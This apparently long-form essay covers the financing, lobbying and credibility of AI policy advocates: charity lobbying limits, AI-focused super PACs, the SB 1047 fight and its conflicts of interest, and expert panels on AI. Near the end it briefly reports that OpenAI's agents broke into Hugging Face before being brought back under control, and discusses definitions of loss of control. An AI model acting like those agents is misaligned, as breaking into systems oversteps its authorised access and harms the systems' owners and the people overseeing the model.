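A think tank with a $350,000 lobbying limit can spend at most a quarter of it, or $87,500, on grassroots lobbying. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the penalty for overspending as 25% of the excess, so a think tank that spent $400,000 on lobbying would owe $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying spending over four years averaged more than one and a half times the limit, or $525,000 a year.

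If the licensing memo took two weeks and cost $6,000 in salary and overheads, it would use less than 2% of the allowance, even if all of it counted as lobbying. A think tank that forbids its analysts "for legal reasons" from ever recommending a bill is much stricter than the law.

The formula lets large organizations spend a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. It caps lobbying spending at $1 million a year, a limit that Congress set in 1976 and that doesn't rise with inflation. A charity's allowance reaches the cap once it spends $17 million a year in total. A charity that spends $70 million can therefore use only about 1.4% of its budget for lobbying, compared with 8.75% for the $4 million think tank.

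### Foundations, registered lobbyists and British charities

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face a stricter rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), any money they spend on lobbying is a taxable expenditure, with exceptions much like those for other charities. A foundation that wants a licensing law can therefore pay for a fair-minded study that endorses one, but it would owe tax if it paid for a campaign to pass the law. This gives foundations a reason to support analysts who at least present both sides.

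The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 separately governs registration as a federal lobbyist. Above a spending threshold, an organization has to register and list an employee as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of her working time on lobbying over three months, or about 13 working days. Contacts with senior executive branch officials count, unlike under the tax rules. Testimony and written answers to an official's request for specific information don't count. Most think tank analysts can stay below the threshold, so an analyst who isn't on the lobbying register may still be trying to change a law. The quarterly figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta come from reports filed under this act.

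British rules rely more on judgement, with no equivalent of the 501(h) formula. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission lets charities campaign for a change in the law if it would serve their charitable purpose, and trustees have to decide how much campaigning is reasonable. Charities can't support a party or make political campaigning their only activity. A think tank whose charitable purpose is education must also present its subject in a balanced way and let readers make up their own minds. One-sided work on a bill can therefore call into question whether a British educational charity's work is charitable, whereas for an American charity it mostly uses up part of a lobbying budget.

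### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

An American organization that wants to lobby without limit can become a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt social-welfare organization. According to the Congressional Research Service (2010), these groups may also support candidates, as long as that isn't their primary activity. Donors can't deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, but the groups don't have to name their donors publicly.

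Many non-profits pair a charity for research with a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. Usually each has its own board, bank account and tax return, and employees who work for both record their hours. If an analyst earning $120,000 spends two days a week on the lobbying side, the 501(c)(4) should pay $48,000 of her salary, plus a share of the rent. A charity that uses the 501(h) formula has to keep such records anyway. Tax Notes' *Records of lobbying and grass roots expenditures* lists staff pay among the costs the charity must track, along with money it gives another organization specifically for direct lobbying.

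The Center for AI Safety is a 501(c)(3), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) that describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organization (Center for AI Safety, 2025). The Action Fund began in 2023 with two employees and revenue of $718,870 (Cause IQ, *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*). It has its own executive director, Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Action Fund Team*).

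But the two organizations share a name, and the Action Fund's website is a section of the charity's. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, quotes the Action Fund's policy counsel praising California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in its profile of the charity. An aide could easily confuse the two as well. Since officials judge research partly by the name on it, the shared name probably helps the Action Fund get meetings. But an official who dislikes the lobbying may also trust the charity's research less, even if the two organizations carefully separate their finances.

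A more distinctive name would reduce the confusion but give up much of the benefit, because the Action Fund would have to build a reputation from nothing. If the two organizations keep the shared name, many readers will treat them as one.

### Who pays for Public First Action

In 2026, two networks spent heavily on the midterm elections, and both combined 501(c)(4)s with super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors and stay independent of candidates.

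| Group | Legal form | Aim | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public First Action** | 501(c)(4) | Stricter AI rules | No |
| **Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values** | Super PACs | Stricter AI rules | Yes |
| **Leading the Future** | Super PAC | Light national rules | Yes |
| **Build American AI** | 501(c)(4) | Light national rules | No |

When a 501(c)(4) gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as the donor, and the original donors stay anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs this way. The group declined to say where the money came from, although "Accountability and Transparency" was the top AI issue on its website. This practice is legal and common, but it is awkward for a group that wants AI companies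 to be more open, and it keeps officials from knowing who is trying to influence them.

Anthropic, then the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, gave the group $20 million in February. Anthropic (2026) announced that the money would support public education and promote safeguards. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, although many news outlets had assumed it would pay for election advertising. Anthropic revealed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction openly.

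A donation restricted to education can still let a 501(c)(4) spend more on elections. These groups usually keep election spending below half of their total spending, to show that elections aren't their primary activity. Suppose a group has only $30 million, all from anonymous donors. It could spend just under $15 million on elections. If a company then adds $40 million for education only, the group can spend the whole $30 million on elections, because that is less than half of $70 million. The company's donation roughly doubles what the group can spend on elections, even though none of it pays for campaign ads.

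Education and campaigning can also look alike. Public First Action ran an ad that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may not count as campaigning because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which was four times Anthropic's first gift. Some individuals, including the Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards.

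### The dispute over OpenAI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future discloses its donors. The largest include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, doesn't disclose its donors.

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave their own money. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in February that the company wouldn't make donations like Anthropic's, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. He told CNN that OpenAI wasn't giving to political committees or 501(c)(4)s because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. One OpenAI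 researcher was pleased that staff could now show the post to congressional aides.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported a different account from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group inside the network. He texted a reporter in May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", and later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said the Brockmans hadn't donated to Build American AI.

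Leamer was in a good position to know who paid him, but he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, and no record of a payment from the company has come out. Lehane's role is better established. OpenAI acknowledges that he gave advice when the super PAC was starting, and neither side denied that he had picked one of the super PAC's two leaders. Build American AI also endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill shortly after OpenAI did. That could be a sign of influence, though the bill had already passed by then, so opposing it would have achieved little.

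Most people who follow AI political spending don't distinguish between the legally separate organizations involved. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the Public First side, said "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" had motivated him (a16z is Andreessen and Horowitz's firm). Gold called Public First Action a super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in political giving by AI developers and a few wealthy individuals, and named OpenAI among the developers. A busy aide is unlikely to keep these organizations separate if specialists and campaign finance lawyers don't.

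### After the November elections

Both networks claimed success in November. When NDTV Profit published its count, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed had won, as had 41 of Leading the Future's 48, and two races were still undecided. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. The networks' most direct fight was a June primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

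That victory led to protests from OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from the super PAC. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election after the primaries, although a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future spent millions on a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina. UA.News reports in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

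The new House will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws and had Public First's support. They may be eager to hear from analysts who favour licensing, while members who won with Leading the Future's help may assume that such analysts are part of the other side's campaign. An analyst at a 501(c)(3) can truthfully tell both groups that the law bars her employer from taking part in elections. That will be harder to explain if her employer has a 501(c)(4) with the same name.

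## Research organizations in the fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps a legislator prepare the bill and then campaigns for it, so the Action Fund was openly acting as an issue advocate. University scientists and other research groups also took sides, while some institutes only explained the bill's text. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

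### What the bill required

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Legislative staff estimated in June that 10^26 operations was about ten times as much computing as any existing model had needed. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, took over the developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

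The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime for a person. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

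Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and couldn't release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

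The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one.

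SB 1047 was milder than the licensing law in the think tank analyst's memo because it didn't require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model. It was closer to a combination of her options for outside audits, incident reporting and liability.

### How the text changed

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote much of it. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), includes the rewritten version, which differs from the final bill in several ways.

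| | Committee version, June | Final version, August |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety standard** | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| **Outside audits** | From 2028, a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release | From 2026, an audit every year |
| **Yearly report on compliance** | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
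| **Fine-tuning threshold** | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| **New state bodies** | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, with no division |

The June version came fairly close to licensing, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final version dropped that requirement.

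Companies and trade groups, as well as the sponsors, influenced the bill's text. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggestions, and that the company said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill but found a mistake in it. An earlier version exempted developers who could show that their model lacked dangerous capabilities, but required them to show this before training it. The Chamber called this a catch-22, and the committee removed the exemption. As a result, every developer of a covered model had to assess its risks, which the Chamber probably did not intend.

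The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### The sponsors and their allies

The Action Fund co-sponsored the bill with Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group now called Encode, and Economic Security California Action. In a California Senate press release, Economic Security's director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its power. Her argument was about corporate power rather than extinction, and Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED that people could support the bill without finding AI takeover plausible.

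Critics and sponsors gave different accounts of who had written the bill. Calvin said Wiener had announced that he wanted to legislate, then asked the sponsors to help work out the details. The sponsors gave technical advice, he said, but Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. The news site Pirate Wires said in *California's Controversial AI Bill* that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". These accounts could both be true, because a legislator can make the final decisions about a text that someone else drafted.

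The June analysis lists 39 registered supporters, including the sponsors. Several do research on AI safety or train people for it, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, is also listed. RAND, CSET and METR appear on neither side's list. Redwood later helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and an official reading its findings could look up its position on SB 1047. That would make it harder to present Redwood as having no views on regulation, though it wouldn't make the findings wrong.

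Nearly all of the 19 registered opponents were business groups, including the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents roadwork safety companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it.

The committee's own staff were not neutral. They opened their analysis with a letter from AI company employees about risks that included human extinction, and called the bill's requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry. But they also printed the opponents' arguments and admitted a serious weakness in the rules on fine-tuning. A legislator who disagreed with their conclusion could have found good reasons in the analysis to vote against the bill.

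### Scientists on both sides

Eminent computer scientists publicly disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called it "technically sound" in Fortune (2024). Four prominent experts described it in an open letter as "remarkably light-touch". But the AI researcher Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) that it was not among the sensible proposals for regulating AI. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted two more academic critics, Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

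Bengio and Li disagreed about the bill, so trusting computer scientists in general didn't help a legislator choose between them. Their expertise in building AI wasn't enough to predict the bill's effects. Whether a "reasonable care" standard would deter developers from publishing their models depended on how courts would apply it and how cautious company lawyers would be.

Some institutes tried to explain the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described both critics' fears for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and Wiener's responses. This was part of an honest broker's job, but an honest broker would also compare the bill with alternatives.

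AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, only describes the bill's text. Its short summary mentions safety protocols, audits, incident reports, the new board and a public computing cluster, but omits the attorney general's power to sue, which mattered a great deal to opponents. Nothing suggests that the editors left this out to help the bill. Still, someone who read only the summary would have struggled to see why the bill was so controversial.

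Brookings scholars acted more like science arbiters. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, recalls that some venture capital firms spread a rumour that SB 1047 would send start-up founders to jail, and that Brookings disputed it. The rumour exaggerated a real penalty, since the June version of the bill required a certification and lying in it would have been perjury. An opponent writing in TIME accepted that the bill became "less bad" once Wiener removed the perjury penalty.

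### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, testified for the bill on 2 July. Two weeks later Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, announced its public launch. It makes tools for testing the safety and security of AI models. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market he had helped legislators create.

Hendrycks replied that an SB 1047 audit, like an accountant's, would check whether a company had done what it promised, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that companies would still need test results for their safety protocols and could use Gray Swan's tools to get them.

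On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it had no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sympathized with the sponsors, later valued the shares he gave up at about $20 million. Shares in a new start-up are hard to price, so this estimate may be far off.

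The bill's drafting history weakens the strongest version of the accusation. Before June the bill had only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors, and the Assembly committee made audits compulsory. Nobody has shown that Hendrycks asked for this change. But Pirate Wires was right that a law requiring safety tests could help a company that sells testing tools, whoever carries out the audits. Hendrycks had a conflict of interest when he testified, and the sponsors would have avoided the dispute if he had given up the shares beforehand.

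He also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, on safety, as Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) pointed out in June. He had tried to limit this conflict of interest from the start; TIME reports that he said he held no xAI shares and took a salary of $1 a year.

### Li's company and its investor

Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill in an op-ed published on 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee, damage open-source software and cripple academic research. The author's note called her a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI" but didn't mention that she had founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Four days before the op-ed, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Wiener to oppose the bill.

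The investment was public, but a reader of the op-ed would have had to search for it. Techyes carries a July news report that names Andreessen Horowitz as a backer of World Labs and says Li had become a partner at Radical Ventures, another of its investors. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, these two firms and a third led the company's first $230 million of funding.

Opponents emphasized Li's academic standing. CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* introduced her as a professor and co-director of a Stanford institute. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill and sided with Li, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Lovely complained in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither the op-ed nor the politicians' statements mentioned Li's start-up. Li doesn't seem to have replied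 publicly.

It is hard to say how much she stood to gain from a veto. The bill would have covered a World Labs model only if the company spent over $100 million, nearly half of that first $230 million, on computing for it. Her investor had broader interests because it backs many AI companies. She wrote that she had spent the past year urging President Biden to invest more in AI research and education, so her worry about universities may well have been sincere. But Doberstein's officials rated academics above every other source, and many readers probably took the op-ed as a Stanford professor's disinterested view. One more sentence in the author's note would have let them judge whether it was disinterested.

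Li couldn't have given up her stake, as Hendrycks did, without leaving the company she ran, so disclosure was her only practical remedy. After Hendrycks gave up his stake, critics had less reason to object to his finances, but they could still object to his beliefs and to the roughly $10 million that the Center for AI Safety had received from Open Philanthropy.

Neither tie shows whether the person was right about the bill. Li's best-known claim was that the bill required a "kill switch" in every large model, which would make programmers afraid that someone could delete the software they were building on. Anyone could check the bill's text for such a requirement. Seven weeks before her op-ed, the Assembly staff had explained that developers only needed to be able to shut down models they controlled themselves, so a downloaded copy would be safe. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus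 answered Li point by point in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, adding that developers only had to take reasonable precautions against specific, severe harms and didn't have to predict every use.

The Assembly staff had found a better argument for her side. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, unless the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of the computing that made a model count as covered. But OpenAI said its models began to behave differently after training on 50 to 100 examples, which takes a minute fraction of that computing. A company that published its model might therefore have to answer for changes it couldn't prevent. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety on these terms, and their remedy was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027.

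### Appeals to public opinion

Both sides also claimed that the public agreed with them. On the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, issued a statement titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024).

A poll on a bill like SB 1047 mostly measures how people react to the description in the question. Few people will say no if a pollster asks whether companies should test the most powerful AI models for the risk of mass casualties before releasing them. Support would probably be much lower if the pollster asked whether the state should be able to fine a software developer millions of dollars over something a stranger did with its product, though both questions describe parts of the bill. A fair question would have to mention the tests, the penalties and the $100 million threshold, and by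 then many respondents would be forming an opinion on the spot.

By September, a poll showing that voters supported safety rules in general also gave Newsom no reason to sign this particular bill, since he said he agreed that California should act before a catastrophe.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for something risky. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep up with the technology.

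Addressing the danger of small models would mean covering more developers, while protecting harmless uses of large models would mean restricting fewer activities. The second objection resembles the Chamber of Commerce's complaint in June that the bill regulated the technology rather than its high-risk uses. Newsom may have taken it from the Chamber or reached it on his own.

His stated reasons didn't include doubts about the sponsors' credibility. He didn't criticize them or mention Hendrycks, effective altruism or anyone's funding, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

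Supporters of the bill didn't believe that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were his real ones. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* agreed. This is plausible, since Newsom began his veto message by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he could also have cared about those companies' jobs and taxes without any pressure, and the message wouldn't show whether he had been pressured.

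### What the campaign achieved

The sponsors' bill did not become law, but it achieved much more than a research paper could have. They helped turn worries about catastrophic risk into a detailed bill that majorities in both houses supported. Companies that the bill would have regulated then had to say which provisions they could accept. Anthropic's suggestions gave officials information they would have struggled to get from a general debate about AI risk.

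The bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed in a joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. They had an obvious reason to describe a defeat this way. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, which works with lawmakers on technology policy, had less of a stake in the bill, but she also expected it to have influence. She predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that other states would copy it or try something similar.

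### What it cost

Support among senators who voted fell from 97% in May to 77% in August as the bill became better known. The sponsors' reputation could explain some of the drop, but so could the opponents' lobbying or senators' second thoughts about the text. Wiener told Reason that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode said he hadn't expected such a large counter-offensive.

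Some attacks on AI safety groups continued after the fight over the bill. Zeff reports that in October 2025, David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accused some of these groups of serving themselves or hidden billionaires. The accusations show that the groups had gained powerful critics, but not that officials trusted the groups less. Nobody seems to have measured officials' trust before and after the campaign.

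The closest thing to a test of whether the sponsors lost credibility came the next year, when Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored a milder AI bill, SB 53, which passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators were evidently still willing to work with both groups. But SB 53 left out the liability that had caused so much trouble, so it might have passed even if its sponsors had lost some credibility. The Action Fund wasn't a sponsor this time, perhaps because it had become a burden to its allies or because it had other priorities.

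Li's undisclosed tie doesn't seem to have hurt her much with Newsom either, since he chose her to help lead the expert panel he set up after the veto. This suggests that an official who likes an expert's conclusion may not care much about her investors. Critics of the sponsors' funding would probably have been just as forgiving of the Center for AI Safety's funding if it had opposed the bill.

Opponents' later accounts were measured. CalChamber thanked Newsom for the veto but called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". At a conference that December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should be a voice in such debates without driving them. "But in that case I was actually driving the conversation," he said, according to Fortune (2024). He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future. He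 shared the stage with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had written a proposal for evidence-based AI policy that Li had also signed. But academics had already been prominent in the fight over SB 1047, and legislators still had to decide which of them to believe.

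## Expert panels that inform without recommending

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI. Governments have set up several expert panels on AI since 2023, partly because members with different knowledge and biases can check one another, which is the reason Pielke gives for preferring committees. These panels usually describe the evidence and leave the choice of policy to governments.

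The Senate aide could read a panel's report instead of the think tank analyst's licensing memo. How much he should trust the report depends on who chose the panel's members, what interests they declared, who could change the text, and how the panel handled disagreements.

### How a panel is built

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is a useful example because member states had to negotiate its design from scratch. According to the UN's *FAQ*, its mandate is to produce a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. It presents the yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could say how long a licensing system would delay new models, but not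 that governments should adopt one.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Secretary-General proposed a list that balanced expertise with region, gender and discipline, and the General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

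The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay, so most panel members need another job. Some work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named one member from Google DeepMind and another from Microsoft. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four members whose main job is at a big American technology company.

Members must disclose to the UN any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Scientific bodies differ in how much of this information they make public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe three approaches in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and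 reports. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

The AI panel differs from the IPCC mainly in how its findings are reviewed. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and each round of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that those countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise, in which a separate advisory council would review the experts' report before publication.

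Without such a council, the panel can work faster and governments can't weaken its findings. But Oweke points out that the founding resolution didn't say how the panel would set its rules of procedure, including those for settling disagreements. A panel can publish a minority's objection, describe the range of views, or look for wording that everyone accepts.

### The International AI Safety Report

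Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, had already led a similar project, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing.

More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate people to an expert advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says. Governments can influence the text through their nominees, but they can't veto any of it. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had supported the first.

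The report makes no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition deals with uncertainty partly by listing gaps in the evidence on each risk. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration in AI as all plausible through 2030, rather than giving a single forecast. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. An aide who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and an analyst who puts it at 10% would both accept that description, but they wouldn't learn from it whose estimate was closer to the truth.

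The interim version went further and printed an objection from one member of the advisory panel, who thought its language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. Readers could see what someone who had followed the drafting objected to, which they couldn't have learned from a general statement that experts disagree.

Bengio himself takes sides on AI policy. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. He also supported SB 1047. He has been open about these positions, so he isn't a stealth advocate in Pielke's sense. But the chair of a scientific report helps choose its writers and has a say over every disputed sentence, and an official who opposes regulation may wonder how he used that influence.

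The 2026 edition gives some evidence that his opinions didn't determine its conclusions. It said that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. A campaigner for a ban would have had little reason to include that finding. Such findings also date quickly, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Whether the break-in contradicts the February finding depends on the definition of loss of control. The safety report described it as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI regained control of its agents. In September the UN panel defined it as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, which is closer to what happened in July. Both definitions are reasonable, but an official who reads both reports could mistake a change of definition for a change in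 the evidence.

### The California working group

Newsom's group had three leaders. Fei-Fei Li had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment joined Anthropic's Trust seven months after the final report. Jennifer Tour Chayes runs the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. The three published a draft on 18 March 2025, took public comments until 8 April and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

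Anthropic, one of those who responded to the draft, welcomed the emphasis on transparency and said it already followed many of the suggested practices, though no law required it to. The final version added evidence that had appeared since March, including companies' own warnings that their newest models might help people make biological weapons.

The group said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill, and it didn't endorse SB 1047's liability rules or propose licensing. But several of its eight principles clearly favour some policies over others. It called for more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

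The group did act as an honest broker on one question, that of which developers a law should cover. It compared several criteria, such as a developer's size, the computing used to train a model and the model's effects once people use it. It said that computing was the best measure of training cost for now, but that most laws should combine it with another criterion. An official could use this comparison to design a strict or a lenient law.

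The group did make recommendations on transparency. It gave less attention to licensing and liability as alternatives, so a governor who read only its report would have found transparency policies described much better than the rest. The group refused to endorse a bill and left legislators to write the details, but it had largely told them which direction to take.

Senator Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to expand his next bill, SB 53, in July 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

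| What the group favoured | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| **Transparency** | The largest developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report on each new frontier model |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report catastrophic risks |
| **Incident reporting** | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
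| **Outside evaluation** | The largest developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but needn't hire any |
| **Thresholds that can change** | The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year, and a state agency reviews the definitions annually |

The link between the group's principles and SB 53 is unusually easy to document, because the bill's opening findings repeat several of the principles almost word for word and describe the group as having recommended them. Legislators evidently thought the group had made recommendations, not only laid out options.

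The group's effect is harder to judge. Wiener had put whistleblower protection into SB 53 before the draft report came out, and SB 1047 had already included safety protocols and incident reporting. The report's main effect may have been to give Newsom a reason to sign a milder version of ideas he had rejected a year earlier. He had chosen the group's leaders, so vetoing a bill that followed their advice would have been awkward.

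### The UN panel's first report and brief

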